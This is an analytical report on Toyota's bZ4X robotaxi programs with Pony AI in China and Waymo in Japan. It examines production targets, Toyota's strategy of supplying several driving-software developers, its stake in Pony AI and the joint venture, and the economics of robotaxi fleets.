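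In February, IAA Mobility's *Toyota and Pony.ai Begin Mass Production of bZ4X-Based Robotaxi in China* (2026) reported that remote staff would continue to monitor the cars and help in complex situations. Lou has said that Pony AI needs only three people to run every 100 robotaxis day to day, but 虎嗅 points out that the company has not made clear whether those three include the remote assistants and engineers.

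Pony AI has published much less about safety than Waymo. Schock found no independent figures for crashes or human interventions involving the bZ4X, which is unsurprising for a service that had just opened. The best indirect evidence is insurance premiums. Pony AI reports that annual premiums for its Gen-7 cars fell by 19% at renewal, from about 50% of a human-driven taxi's premium in 2025 to about 40%.

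An insurer that charges less than half the usual price probably expects fewer or cheaper claims. But a premium also depends on how much the policy covers and how much the insurer wants the business, so it can't replace crash rates like those Waymo publishes. The discount was based almost entirely on the Aion V and the Arcfox, because the bZ4X had no record of public service when Pony AI reported the discount.

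### The target of 1,000 cars

In February, the partners planned to produce more than 1,000 bZ4X robotaxis during 2026, according to Pony AI's release *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis*. Jiemian's *Pony.ai rolls out first mass-produced Bozhi 4X robotaxi with Toyota partners* described the plan as deploying about 1,000. Deploying a car is harder than producing it, because it still needs testing and a permit before it can carry anyone. In April, Pony AI also spoke of deploying 1,000 "this year".

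By November, at least some coverage no longer mentioned the deadline. Schock reports a goal of about 1,000 bZ4Xs in large Chinese cities but gives no date, and notes that the launch news omitted the fare and the number of cars in Guangzhou. The partners may still intend to reach 1,000 by the end of December, but Pony AI did not list that goal among the 2026 targets it confirmed to investors on 18 November.

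Neither Pony AI nor Toyota appears to have published a count of bZ4X robotaxis, whether built or in service. Pony AI has published such numbers for the other Gen-7 models. *Pony.ai and BAIC BJEV Deepen Strategic Partnership* reported that more than 600 Arcfox robotaxis had left the production line by January 2026. *Pony.ai and Chenqi Mobility Launch Joint Robotaxi Fleet*, published in March, announced the delivery of more than 100 Gen-7 cars to a ride-hailing company. Since Pony AI announced a delivery of that size, it would probably have announced several hundred bZ4Xs too, so the missing count suggests that the number is still small.

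The available totals cover Pony AI's whole fleet, including all three Gen-7 models and older cars. The January figure comes from *Pony.ai Expands Robotaxi Commercialization With ATBB*.

| Date | Pony AI robotaxis, all models |
|---|---|
| Before the Gen-7 expansion | 270 |
| January 2026 | More than 1,159 |
| April 2026 | More than 1,400 |
| 30 September 2026 | 2,768 |
| Target for the end of 2026 | 3,500 |

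Pony AI is on course to meet its overall target, which it raised from 3,000 during the year. It needs to add 732 cars in the last three months of 2026, or about eight a day, and it added between eight and nine a day from late April to the end of September.

The same figures make 1,000 bZ4Xs in service by the end of the year look unlikely. Even if all 732 additional cars were bZ4Xs, reaching 1,000 would require at least 268 to have been in the fleet by 30 September, almost seven weeks before rides in the model opened to the public. That is possible if Pony AI counts cars in testing. If it counts only cars in passenger service, it would have to exceed its overall target or retire older cars to reach 1,000 bZ4Xs, and do so within about six weeks, starting from a single district.

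The original goal of producing 1,000 cars is easier to reach. It requires an average of about three cars a day from the first car in February to the end of December, which is very little for a car plant. Factory capacity is therefore unlikely to hold the program back. GAC Toyota could have built many cars that are still waiting for tests or permits. 陈 warns that putting a mass-produced car into demonstration service isn't the same as large-scale commercialization. Its success will depend on how efficiently and reliably the cars run, and on what they cost to maintain.

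The timing of the bZ4X robotaxi matters more to Toyota than the number built, since even 1,000 cars would be about 0.01% of the group's annual production. The bZ4X reached the public a year after the BAIC and GAC models, and Pony AI expanded to more than 2,700 robotaxis without waiting for it. Toyota has not been essential to Pony AI's growth, although it is the company's oldest partner among the makers of the Gen-7 cars whose history is described here.

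### The lead over Waymo's program

Pony AI's program is roughly a year ahead of Waymo's in both production and public service. GAC Toyota built its first bZ4X robotaxi in February 2026, while Toyota has not announced the start of production at Takaoka. Pony AI's version already carries public passengers, but Waymo's will not begin test operations in Japan until 2027. If Waymo also took about seven months to go from road testing to public service, its bZ4X would carry its first public passengers in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

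## Three views of Toyota's choice to supply several driving companies

Toyota has explained in its announcements why it wants partners, but not why it wants two that compete with each other. Executives, analysts and journalists have offered three views, mostly about carmakers in general. The most favorable is that each company should do what it does best, with Toyota building cars and specialists writing the software. Critics reply that a carmaker that buys its driving system from another company gives up the part of the business that will be worth most. The third, more practical view is that Toyota needs several partners because no self-driving company can operate in every country where Toyota sells cars.

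### The case for a division of labor

Hiroki Nakajima, the Toyota executive vice president who spoke for the company in October 2026, explained the choice in terms of safety. "No single company can achieve the goal of zero traffic accidents alone," he said in Toyota's announcement, adding that safety technology makes the biggest difference when it reaches as many people as possible. Five days before Waymo and Toyota announced their preliminary agreement in April 2025, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, similarly told investors, "We can't possibly do it all ourselves," according to Automotive News' *Toyota and Waymo tie-up could reshape the self-driving tech landscape* (2025). Even Woven by Toyota, which has the most to lose if Toyota buys its software elsewhere, described collaboration across the industry as important.

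Companies say such things about most partnerships. The argument behind the remarks is more substantial, and it depends on three premises:

1. Building reliable cars in large numbers is hard, and a software company can't learn it quickly.
2. Driving software needs continual spending and scarce researchers, which carmakers struggle to provide.
3. A carmaker that supplies several developers can sell cars whichever of them succeeds.

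Few people dispute that building cars is hard. Even *SAIC and Huawei will not choose comfort* (Dàyǎn, 2021), which mostly defends carmakers that want their own software, points out that Tesla and the Chinese electric-car companies NIO and XPeng all delivered their early cars late and came close to bankruptcy. Panigrahi told reporters in March 2026 that Waymo's focus was its driving system, not car manufacturing. The Autonomy Economy argued that Toyota could offer Waymo more in Tokyo than any other partner, because it can build in volume, export worldwide and perhaps help with Japanese regulators.

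Yu Lei (2026), an article for the Chinese trade outlet 汽车产经, defends the premise about software most fully. Yu argues that Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai fell short with their own driving systems because they treated driving software as a project that would one day be finished. The usual explanation is that the old carmakers started late or spent too little, but Yu says they started early and spent billions. A car project has a fixed budget, a deadline and a technical target, and several future models may depend on it, so its managers protect the schedule.

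The basic design of driving software has changed repeatedly. Developers first relied on detailed maps and hand-written rules. They then moved to neural networks that build an overhead picture of the car's surroundings, and later to "end-to-end" networks that turn sensor data into driving decisions. The latest designs combine vision, language and action in one model. After each change, developers had to adapt or rebuild their training data, tools and computing systems. XPeng finished its first vision-language-action model, then abandoned it after finding a more promising design. A manager at a traditional carmaker would have had trouble explaining months of work that never reached a car.

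Yu adds two reasons why money alone doesn't solve the problem. Good AI researchers want to work with other good researchers, so the strongest teams keep getting stronger. Investors also see Tesla's research as the source of its future growth, while they see research at Toyota or Volkswagen mainly as a cost. Tesla's share price held up even as its car sales fell in 2024 and 2025.

This explains why a rich carmaker might buy a driving system, but not why it should work with more than one developer. The argument for that rests on the claim that a carmaker should not depend on a single winner. Augustin Wegscheider, who co-leads the Center for Mobility Innovation at Boston Consulting Group, told Automotive News that carmakers were smart to place "multiple partnership bets in parallel". He also thought they should find partners for Level 4 private cars instead of developing the technology themselves,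 because such cars were still some way off.

Developers can also work with several carmakers. *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership* (Herger, 2026) lists the bZ4X as the fourth model on Waymo's roster, after the Jaguar I-PACE, the Ojai and Hyundai's Ioniq 5. S&P Global (2026) reports that Hyundai plans to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028. Working with several developers protects Toyota if one of them fails, but gives it little power over a developer that has three other cars to choose from.

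### What happened to carmakers' own projects

Defenders of the division of labor can point to expensive failures such as Argo AI. Ford put $1 billion into the self-driving company in 2017, and Volkswagen later committed another $2.6 billion. In October 2022 Ford decided to spend on driver assistance instead, and Volkswagen also withdrew. *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) puts Ford's write-down at $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, estimated that the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4, "and yet no one has a profitable business model at scale", according to Covering Companies' *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals* (2022). He also said in a statement to Fortune (2022) that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves", which is close to the reasoning for Toyota's partnerships.

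General Motors lasted longer and spent more. It bought the robotaxi company Cruise for nearly $1 billion, and total investment in Cruise from 2016 passed $10 billion, according to *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024). In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise paused its service, and for more than a year GM executives insisted the robotaxis would soon return (Mathews, 2024). GM stopped the funding in December 2024. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business took "quite a bit of capital", according to *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (RetailWire, 2024).

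GM (2024) expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving the robotaxi business, but it planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own and keep developing driving software, with the goal of fully autonomous private cars. Cruise's end is therefore good evidence against a carmaker paying for a robotaxi service by itself, but weaker evidence against a carmaker writing its own software. GM's choice is almost the opposite of Toyota's choice to supply cars for robotaxi services and get their driving systems from other companies.

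The most recent and most disputed failure is the Automated Driving Alliance, which Volkswagen's software subsidiary, CARIAD, and the car-parts manufacturer Bosch formed in 2022. They planned to have a first product in cars by 2023. It would handle hands-free city driving at Level 2, where the driver must keep watching the road, and motorway driving at Level 3, where the driver can look away but must take over when asked. On 1 July 2026 CARIAD (2026) announced that the partners had successfully completed their work, with a Level 2 system that Volkswagen will put in a small electric car in 2027.

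Press reports are less favorable. According to newmobility.news' *VW and Bosch end Automated Driving Alliance (ADA)* (2026), the contract ran to the end of 2029, but Volkswagen's own teams considered the technology uncompetitive and the company doubted that the alliance would reach Level 3 soon enough. Evertiq's *Volkswagen weighs ending autonomous driving partnership with Bosch* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper Bild that the project had cost about €1.5 billion. The press version is more convincing because Volkswagen is reportedly looking for a new partner, with the Israeli company Mobileye and the British start-up Wayve as the likely candidates. However, Bosch says it has orders from several carmakers for the software the alliance produced.

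The Volkswagen case only partly applies to robotaxis, because the alliance never attempted Level 4 and one of its two members was an outside supplier. Hyundai's experience is closer to a true in-house effort. Yu writes that Korean media reported in 2026 that Hyundai's own driving model, Atria AI, scored 25 out of 100 for maturity in an internal test.

These cases show that driving systems are slow and expensive to develop, but they are weaker evidence that carmakers are especially bad at developing them. Uber, which isn't a carmaker, also gave up on developing driverless cars. Cruise and Argo AI were start-ups with their own engineers, much like Waymo, and they closed when their owners stopped funding them. Alphabet has kept funding Waymo since 2009. The owners' patience may have mattered as much as their skill. GM's shareholders had little patience left, and Garrett Nelson, an analyst at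 CFRA Research, called the company's withdrawal a step in the right direction.

Farley's remark is also four years old. In April 2025, Sam Abuelsamid of the research company Telemetry similarly told Automotive News that nobody had found a business model that worked. Since then, Waymo has doubled its weekly rides, and Pony AI reports that its cars cover their direct costs in two cities. Leaving the driving system to another company meant giving up little while robotaxis lost money, but it may prove a large loss for a carmaker if they become profitable.

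### The "soul" of the car

China's car industry has argued for years about whether carmakers should rely on outside companies for their driving systems. At a shareholder meeting in 2021, Chen Hong, then chairman of the state-owned Shanghai carmaker SAIC, rejected the idea of taking a complete system from the technology company Huawei. CnEVPost's *SAIC chairman rules out using Huawei's self-driving technology* (2021) quotes him as saying that with such a deal, Huawei "becomes the soul and SAIC becomes the body". SAIC wanted to control the technology itself. Huawei responded that such partnerships did not suit every carmaker, DIGITIMES reported.

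No prominent critic appears to have accused Toyota of this by name. Herger comes closest, writing that Toyota's interest in Waymo's software for private cars leaves the future of its own software subsidiary unclear. The case against Toyota therefore has to be drawn from what others have written about SAIC and Tesla.

Dàyǎn described what SAIC stood to lose, starting with its place in the industry. Bosch had supplied carmakers with essential parts such as anti-lock brakes for decades without threatening them, because drivers didn't choose a car for its Bosch parts. But Huawei put its badge on the cars with its system, and buyers began to notice models they had previously ignored. Dàyǎn also expected a carmaker that stopped developing its own software to fall further behind, because its competitors would keep collecting driving data and improving their algorithms. Huawei already had other customers,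 so SAIC could not expect exclusivity. After a crash, the two companies would also have trouble agreeing on who was responsible.

Most of these worries apply to Toyota. The worry about the badge applies more strongly, because people who buy a car with Huawei's system still choose the car, while robotaxi passengers usually choose only a service. Toyota has not announced any role in booking rides in Tokyo. Waymo and Pony AI, like Huawei, work with Toyota's competitors, which can benefit from driving data collected in a bZ4X.

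Carmakers have turned down a similar role before. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi formed an alliance with carmakers, hoping its huge demand would lower vehicle prices. Dàyǎn writes that the carmakers wanted the orders but did not want to become contract manufacturers. By 2021 the alliance had produced only one model, the D1, which DiDi developed with the Chinese carmaker BYD.

Ni's *SAIC sells its 'soul' to Huawei* imagines an extreme case of this fear, in which Mercedes-Benz leaves the chassis, cabin and powertrain to suppliers and only assembles the cars. Toyota is far from that point, since it still engineers everything except the driving system. But Ni also describes three ways Huawei works with carmakers, and these show where Toyota might be vulnerable. In the first, Huawei sells only parts. In the second, it provides the whole driving system for a car that the carmaker designs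 and sells. In the third and closest, it also takes charge of design and sales, and the carmaker has little bargaining power. Toyota's deal with Waymo divides the engineering roughly as in the second arrangement, but Waymo deals with the passengers, much as Huawei deals with the buyers in the third.

SAIC, the carmaker that had most resisted outside driving systems, eventually changed its mind and began buying them from two companies. Its net profit fell by 93% in the third quarter of 2024, and that year BYD replaced it as China's bestselling carmaker. In February 2025 news broke that SAIC and Huawei would launch a car brand, Shangjie, to be sold through Huawei's network. China Daily reported that SAIC had assigned more than 5,000 employees and an initial 6 billion yuan to the brand. By May 2026 SAIC was also showing a car with a driving system from another Chinese supplier, Momenta, according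 to TechInsights' *2026 Beijing Auto Show* (2026).

SAIC had other problems, so Chen was not necessarily wrong. Sales at its joint ventures with Volkswagen and GM had slumped, and its two electric brands had been competing with each other. The clearer lesson is that a carmaker is likely to get better terms if it makes a deal while it is strong. In 2021 SAIC was the stronger company and Huawei's car business was new. By 2025 Huawei's most successful partnership was selling more than 30,000 cars in a good month, and SAIC needed help. Toyota has made its agreements while it is still the world's largest carmaker and Waymo needs cars, so it should have been able to get better terms than SAIC could, though nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

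The best argument for a carmaker keeping its driving system in-house is Tesla, which has done so successfully. By Mathews's count, it was the only pure carmaker still pursuing robotaxis after GM left. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has criticized services like Waymo's as too expensive to scale, CBT News reported in 2025. Tesla first sold driver assistance to private buyers, who paid for the software and supplied driving data to improve it, which helped sell more cars. By April 2026 Tesla was running cars without a supervisor in Austin and had extended the service downtown. Yu thinks companies such as Tesla and XPeng have to develop their own systems because driving software is a large part of why people buy their cars. If they bought it from a supplier, their competitors could buy it too.

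Toyota would seem well placed to do the same because it sells so many cars. In late 2024, customers of GM, another large carmaker, were driving more than 10 million miles a month with its hands-free system, Super Cruise. At that rate, they would match Waymo's 271 million published driverless miles in a little over two years. The miles aren't equivalent, because GM's drivers have to watch the road and GM doesn't necessarily record everything the car's sensors detect. Still, Toyota could have a much larger source of data than any robotaxi fleet if it equipped its cars to collect it.

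The claim that Toyota is giving this value away has a weakness, though, because Toyota has no robotaxi business to lose and still sells cars to private buyers. It would suffer only if robotaxi rides replaced many of those sales, or if buyers began choosing private cars for their driving systems. Toyota's continuing talks with Waymo about private cars therefore matter more to this argument than the taxis do. Abuelsamid thought the two companies could develop a driver-assistance product to compete with Mobileye's, and that buyers might gladly pay for a car that let them take their eyes off the road on a long trip. If buyers start asking for Toyotas with Waymo's system, Toyota will have the problem that Chen described.

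### A different developer for each market

A simpler explanation for the number of partners is that no one driving company can operate in every country. In the strongest version of this view, Toyota chooses the best company that can operate in each market, and would need fewer partners if one of them could operate everywhere. Wegscheider is the only named analyst who comes close to this view. He recommended parallel bets "especially as you look at different geographies", but did not claim that borders were the only reason for them or that they left carmakers no choice.

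The two bZ4X programs fit the argument well so far, because the companies have not announced any city where the two versions would compete. Herger expects Waymo's version to reach London and other cities in 2028.

Other carmakers also use different suppliers in China than elsewhere. Yu reports that Mercedes-Benz works with Momenta in China but has chosen a system from the American chipmaker Nvidia for other countries. Volkswagen has a joint venture in China with the local company Horizon Robotics and is expanding its work with Mobileye elsewhere. These arrangements are for private cars, so robotaxi permits can't be the whole explanation. Chinese rules might still be responsible, or carmakers might find that local suppliers' systems drive better in Chinese cities.

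The argument works less well outside China. Pony AI has a commercial service in Zagreb, so it could one day compete with Waymo in Europe. In Japan, May Mobility has started a project with the e-Palette, a Toyota vehicle for self-driving services, according to Automotive News. Dividing markets by country doesn't explain why Toyota would want both May Mobility and Waymo there.

It is also doubtful that Toyota picked the strongest company in each market. It formed its partnership with Pony AI in 2019, when nobody could have known which Chinese developer would do best, and comparing them is still difficult. The Autonomy Economy complained in April 2026 that there was little information about how well Chinese robotaxis perform, after cars from Pony AI's competitor Baidu stopped all over Wuhan. It is easier to believe that Toyota works with a capable company that it already knows and that can get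 permission to operate. Local ties matter to the developers as well. A Waymo spokesperson said in 2025 that a strong partner like Toyota would help if Waymo went ahead with a full service in Japan.

This explanation is compatible with the other two. Toyota could leave the software to specialists because they are better at it, need a different specialist in China, and still be giving away something valuable in both places.

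### Where the views part

The division of labor benefits Toyota only if it makes a reasonable profit from selling and servicing cars. Critics would expect the developers to keep most of the fares and make carmakers compete on price. Hyundai's reported order, potentially worth $2.5 billion, shows that a supplier's sales can be large, but not how profitable they are. In Guangzhou, Toyota may also earn money after selling the cars because it helps look after the fleet, which 陈 describes as a carmaker's move into operations.

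Toyota may use different developers because the law forces it to. If Waymo can't get permission to operate in China, and Pony AI faces similar barriers in Waymo's markets, Toyota would have needed both even if it had wanted to back only one, so having two partners reveals little about its strategy. If either company could legally serve most of Toyota's markets, Toyota chose to have two, and its business interests must explain why.

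**Will Toyota keep a driving system of its own?** Yu writes that advanced automated driving has gradually become less central to Toyota's technology plans, although Toyota reportedly still plans its own system for passenger cars from 2028. A competitive system would let Toyota use Waymo and Pony AI for taxis without depending on them for private cars. Without one, Toyota would negotiate with Waymo over private cars from much the same position as SAIC with Huawei.

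## Who owns, operates and earns in each program

Toyota builds the car in both programs. In China, it also invests in Pony AI, belongs to a joint venture and helps maintain the fleet. In Japan, it has announced only that it will build the car and install Waymo's hardware.

| Role | Pony AI's bZ4X in China | Waymo's bZ4X in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the car | Toyota, with Pony AI setting requirements for the robotaxi version | Toyota; Waymo's part undisclosed |
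| Builds it | GAC Toyota | Toyota |
| Installs the driving system | GAC Toyota | Toyota |
| Owns the fleet | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Maintains it | Pony AI and Toyota | Undisclosed |
| Takes the booking | Pony AI, directly or through WeChat and Alipay | Waymo's service; other apps undisclosed |
| Receives the fare | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Most of the undisclosed items concern money. A fleet's owner loses money when the cars stand idle and normally has the first claim on what they earn, so knowing who owns each fleet would show how much risk Toyota has accepted. In Guangzhou, Pony AI probably collects the fare first because it takes the bookings, but it hasn't said how much it passes on. Waymo hasn't said who will own the cars in the Tokyo service it is preparing with Nihon Kotsu and GO, or how the three companies will divide the fares.

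### Toyota's stake in Pony AI

Toyota invested $400 million in Pony AI in February 2020 (Ding, 2020, *China's Pony.ai Secures $400 Million from Toyota to Develop Driverless Cars*). It held 42,453,831 shares, or 9.8% of the company, on 31 March 2026, according to Pony AI's annual filing to American regulators, which was published in Hong Kong as an *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026). Toyota was the largest shareholder after Jun Peng, Pony AI's co-founder and chief executive.

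The stake gives Toyota little control. Peng and the chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, own special shares with ten votes each, so Toyota's 9.8% of the shares carries only 3.6% of the votes, while Peng alone has 51.6% of the votes. Hong Kong's listing rules require one vote per share on certain reserved matters, but Peng's 13.8% of the shares is still larger than Toyota's 9.8%.

Toyota probably still owns its 42,453,831 shares in Pony AI, though only a newer filing from Toyota would settle this. Quiver Quantitative, a website that tracks share trading, lists Toyota as having removed all of them from its portfolio in the last quarter of 2025. Pony AI's figure for March 2026 doesn't disprove this, because it relies on a form that Toyota filed in February 2025. But Pony AI's *Annual Report 2025* also lists the full holding at 31 December 2025, in a table of the large shareholdings that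 Hong Kong law requires companies to record, and a sale of that size should have appeared there. Pony AI listed its shares in Hong Kong during the same quarter, so Toyota may have moved its holding out of the American-traded form that such websites follow.

One of Pony AI's seven directors, Takeo Hamada, joined Toyota in 1991 and is executive vice president of its China arm. He became a Pony AI director in October 2023, two months after the China arm agreed to form the joint venture. Pony AI does not say in its account of his career that Toyota nominated him, and as a director he owes his duties to Pony AI. In practice he gives Toyota a limited voice on the board, since he sits on none of its four committees. Pony AI's rules let a director vote on a contract in which he has an interest if he discloses that interest, so Hamada could in principle vote on a deal with Toyota.

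Toyota provides very little of Pony AI's revenue. It paid the company $612,000 for engineering services in 2023, $107,000 in 2024 and $75,000 in 2025, when Pony AI's total revenue was $90 million. A carmaker buying a driving system for its own models would pay far more. Toyota's investment makes more sense as a claim on Pony AI's future profits and a way to stay close to its technology.

### The joint venture in China

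Toyota has a second interest in Pony AI's business through the joint venture. Pony AI, Toyota's China arm and GAC Toyota agreed in August 2023 to form the venture with a planned investment of more than 1 billion yuan, then about $139 million, according to *Pony.ai and Toyota to Form Joint Venture to Advance Mass Production*. GAC Toyota would supply the cars, and EVMagz reported that the venture would also use its dealer network.

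*Pony.ai, Toyota China, GAC Toyota to launch Robotaxi fleet in China* (Gabriella, 2024) reported on 25 April 2024 that the joint venture's registration was nearly complete. MarkLines' *JV among GAC Toyota, Toyota China, and Pony.ai established* gives the founding date as 1 May, presumably of the same year. The company, Zhuifeng Intelligent Technology, has a registered capital of 798 million yuan, which is the amount its shareholders commit to pay in.

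The venture is the most likely owner of the bZ4X fleet. MarkLines reports that the venture planned to introduce 1,000 of the cars in its first phase. Its capital equals 798,000 yuan for each of those cars, more than it would need if it only coordinated its partners' work. Pony AI's annual report also includes the 1,000 cars in its "joint deployment model", in which partners pay for vehicles and share the returns. These reports are only indirect evidence of who owns the bZ4Xs now running in Nansha.

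It is also unclear how the venture's shares are divided. Pony AI accounts for the venture by the equity method, which companies generally use for businesses they influence but don't control, often with 20% to 50% of the shares. Pony AI therefore probably doesn't hold a majority. The other two partners, Toyota's China arm and GAC Toyota, may together hold a majority.

If the venture does own the cars, Toyota has a stake in both the seller, GAC Toyota, and the buyer. Toyota and GAC share GAC Toyota's profit from selling the cars, and Toyota also shares in whatever the venture earns from them afterwards. A higher price would benefit GAC Toyota at the venture's expense, so the price is a poor guide to Toyota's overall gain. Pony AI did little business with the venture before production began, charging it $1.1 million for engineering services in 2025 and nothing in the two years before.

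Maintenance offers Toyota another source of income. At 300 kilometres a day, a robotaxi would cover about 110,000 kilometres a year and wear out tyres, brake parts and suspension joints much faster than a private car. But Toyota has no special position in maintenance. Pony AI's annual report describes using its carmakers' after-sales networks in general for repairs, maintenance and charging, and it names BAIC's and GAC's networks when describing the partnerships with those two companies.

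### No disclosed stake or fare share with Waymo

Toyota's October 2026 announcement mentions no comparable financial ties to Waymo, such as an investment, a joint venture or a share of the fares. Toyota's only visible income from the program is therefore from selling the cars, and perhaps spare parts and servicing later. Nothing the companies have said suggests a fee per ride or per kilometre, though they could have agreed one without announcing it.

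Toyota may also expect to benefit from its continuing talks with Waymo about private cars. Access to a leading driving system could be worth more to Toyota than the margin on a few thousand taxis. The talks have not produced an announced product, so Toyota has yet to earn anything from them.

Toyota owns almost a tenth of Pony AI, which makes it hard to see Toyota as a neutral supplier, since a company that only wanted to sell cars to every developer would not need such a stake. The timing partly explains the difference between the programs. Toyota bought into Pony AI six years before the robotaxi entered production, when Pony AI was a young developer that needed money as well as cars. Waymo has Alphabet behind it and needs Toyota's money much less.

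### Who could replace whom

Waymo and Pony AI both use cars from other manufacturers as well as Toyota. Waymo uses Jaguars, Zeekrs and Hyundais, and Pony AI has BAIC and GAC models with the same driving system as the bZ4X. Toyota works with both companies and could give more of its business to either.

Replacing the bZ4X takes time because the driving company has to adapt its system to another car and validate it again. Pony AI needed about nine months to get from its first production bZ4X to public service. A carmaker already in production therefore has some protection against being replaced, at least until the driving company chooses its next model.

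Toyota's leverage over Pony AI has probably weakened since 2020. Pony AI raised more than $800 million from its Hong Kong listing in November 2025 and had $1.15 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of September 2026, so it no longer needs Toyota's funding. Its annual report also describes upgraded agreements with BAIC and GAC to deploy cars together abroad. The plan for 1,000 bZ4Xs, by contrast, covers only the largest Chinese cities, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*.

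GAC makes the Aion V and owns part of GAC Toyota, which makes the bZ4X robotaxi, so it benefits whichever car Pony AI orders. Toyota loses sales if Pony AI chooses more Aion Vs instead of bZ4Xs.

Toyota has more to offer Waymo, including a Japanese factory and right-hand-drive cars for Waymo's first two overseas markets. Zeekr's Chinese-built cars face heavy American tariffs, which makes Hyundai the most serious alternative. If Hyundai's reported order of 50,000 cars is worth $2.5 billion, the price averages $50,000 a car. Toyota would struggle to charge Waymo much more than that for a similar vehicle.

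Toyota could lose either customer with little harm, since a thousand cars are a tiny part of its output. This makes it easier for Toyota to refuse a low price, but not to get a high one. Waymo would also be harder for Toyota to replace than Toyota would be for Waymo, because several large carmakers can build a suitable electric car, while few developers have run driverless public rides on Waymo's scale. Toyota's bargaining position will improve if driving systems become easier to buy, which is an assumption behind the argument for supplying several developers.

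### How Pony AI makes money

Pony AI's accounts show how a robotaxi developer earns money, while Waymo's announcements with Toyota do not. Pony AI's unaudited results for the third quarter of 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, report strong growth and continuing losses.

| Millions of US dollars | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi services | 6.7 | 17.8 | +165.4% |
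| Self-driving trucks | 10.2 | 18.0 | +76.3% |
| Technology for other companies' vehicles | 8.6 | 8.9 | +3.4% |
| **Total revenue** | **25.4** | **44.6** | **+75.2%** |
| Operating loss | 69.7 | 68.7 | −1.4% |
| Net loss | 61.6 | 136.3 | +121% |

The net loss more than doubled mainly because Pony AI's investments in other companies fell in value, so the operating loss is a better guide to its own business. After the direct costs of its sales, Pony AI made a gross profit of $7.9 million, and it spent $76.6 million on research, sales and administration. At the same gross margin of 17.8%, it would need about $430 million in quarterly revenue to cover that spending, nearly ten times what it had.

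A Gen-7 car's insurance premium is now about 40% of a human-driven taxi's, which helps, but insurance is only one of the costs. Pony AI used $78.2 million of cash in the quarter, including capital spending. At that rate, its reserves would last more than three and a half years.

Pony AI hopes to improve its margins by having other businesses own more of the cars. Its chief financial officer, Haojun Wang, explained the arrangement in 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). Pony AI equips a robotaxi with its driving system, a ride-hailing platform finds the passengers, and a local operator manages and maintains the fleet. Pony AI then takes a share of the revenue or a licence fee for as long as the car works.

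Under this model, Pony AI can earn a single payment from selling a car, licence fees while the partner uses the driving system, and operating income that depends on the car's number of rides. The sale brings in cash early, and the licence should have the higher margin because another copy of the software costs little. For example, Pony AI's delivery of Aion Vs to the ride-hailing company Chenqi Mobility in March came with a licensing agreement, according to *Pony.ai and Chenqi Mobility Launch Joint Robotaxi Fleet*.

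虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) calculates that Pony AI's revenue from products rose by 124.5% in the first nine months of 2026, against 66% for services, and attributes the rise in products mainly to robotaxis delivered to partners. The article also makes the most important objection to the model, that selling a car transfers the cost of owning it but doesn't create passengers. If partners can't find enough passengers, they won't order more cars, and Pony AI's later fees will fall too.

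The robotaxi figures support this caution. Revenue from passenger fares grew by almost 400%, but Pony AI doesn't report it separately from other robotaxi income. The highest daily revenue per Gen-7 car in its annual report is 394 yuan, recorded in Shenzhen on 22 March 2026. If every car in the fleet had earned that much every day of the third quarter, fares would have totaled about 86 million yuan, but robotaxi revenue was 119 million. Unless average daily revenue per car had risen above that record by then, more than a quarter of robotaxi revenue came from sources other than fares, most likely car deliveries.

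The bZ4X could not have contributed much to those fares, because its public service in Guangzhou began after the quarter ended. But in August, *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services* described the Toyota model as already in service in China's largest cities, which may refer to a limited trial.

Future orders are also less certain than some coverage suggests. 每日经济新闻 reports that Uber and other partners have committed to more than 4,000 robotaxis abroad, but according to Pony AI's own results, the agreements for those vehicles are still under negotiation. The results come from a regulatory filing, so they are safer to rely on.

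Toyota and Pony AI thus both prefer to earn money by supplying a fleet without owning all of it. But some company has to pay for the cars and bear the loss if too few people ride in them. In China, the joint venture would split that risk between them. Toyota has not announced that it will take on any of that risk in the Waymo program.

### A worked example with 1,000 cars

A rough calculation shows how the sale of the cars compares with their fares. It uses the Chinese program, for which more figures are available, and treats Toyota as a plain supplier with no share in the fleet. The assumptions are:

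- Toyota's side sells each car, without the driving kit, for 200,000 yuan (about $29,800). This is a round number, because the actual price is undisclosed.
- Each car lasts 600,000 kilometres, the driving system's design life as the Shanghai Municipal Government reported it, or 2,000 working days at 300 kilometres a day.
- Each car brings in 394 yuan (about $59) on every working day.

Toyota's side would receive a one-time sum of 200 million yuan (about $30 million). The cars would bring in 788 million yuan (about $118 million) over their working lives, almost four times as much.

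Daily revenue is the weakest assumption. The latest figure per car, 394 yuan, comes from Pony AI's best day in one city, when its cars averaged 25 orders each. It also comes from other models, because the bZ4X was not yet carrying the public. The working life matters too, because a car that drives less each day takes longer to reach its distance limit.

| Case | Revenue per car per day | Working days | Revenue from 1,000 cars | Compared with Toyota's sale |
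|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record revenue every day | 394 yuan | 2,000 | 788 million yuan | 3.9 times |
| Half the record | 197 yuan | 2,000 | 394 million yuan | 2 times |
| Record revenue, but 200 km a day | 394 yuan | 3,000 | 1,182 million yuan | 5.9 times |

A higher car price would narrow the gap. At $50,000, the price implied by Hyundai's reported order, the fares in the first case would be about 2.4 times the price of the car.

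Fares exceed the price of the car in every case, as they must for a fleet to survive. They also have to cover the driving kit, electricity, repairs, insurance, cleaning and remote staff, so the extra 588 million yuan in the first case is not profit. Toyota's 200 million is not profit either, because most of it would go on parts and labor.

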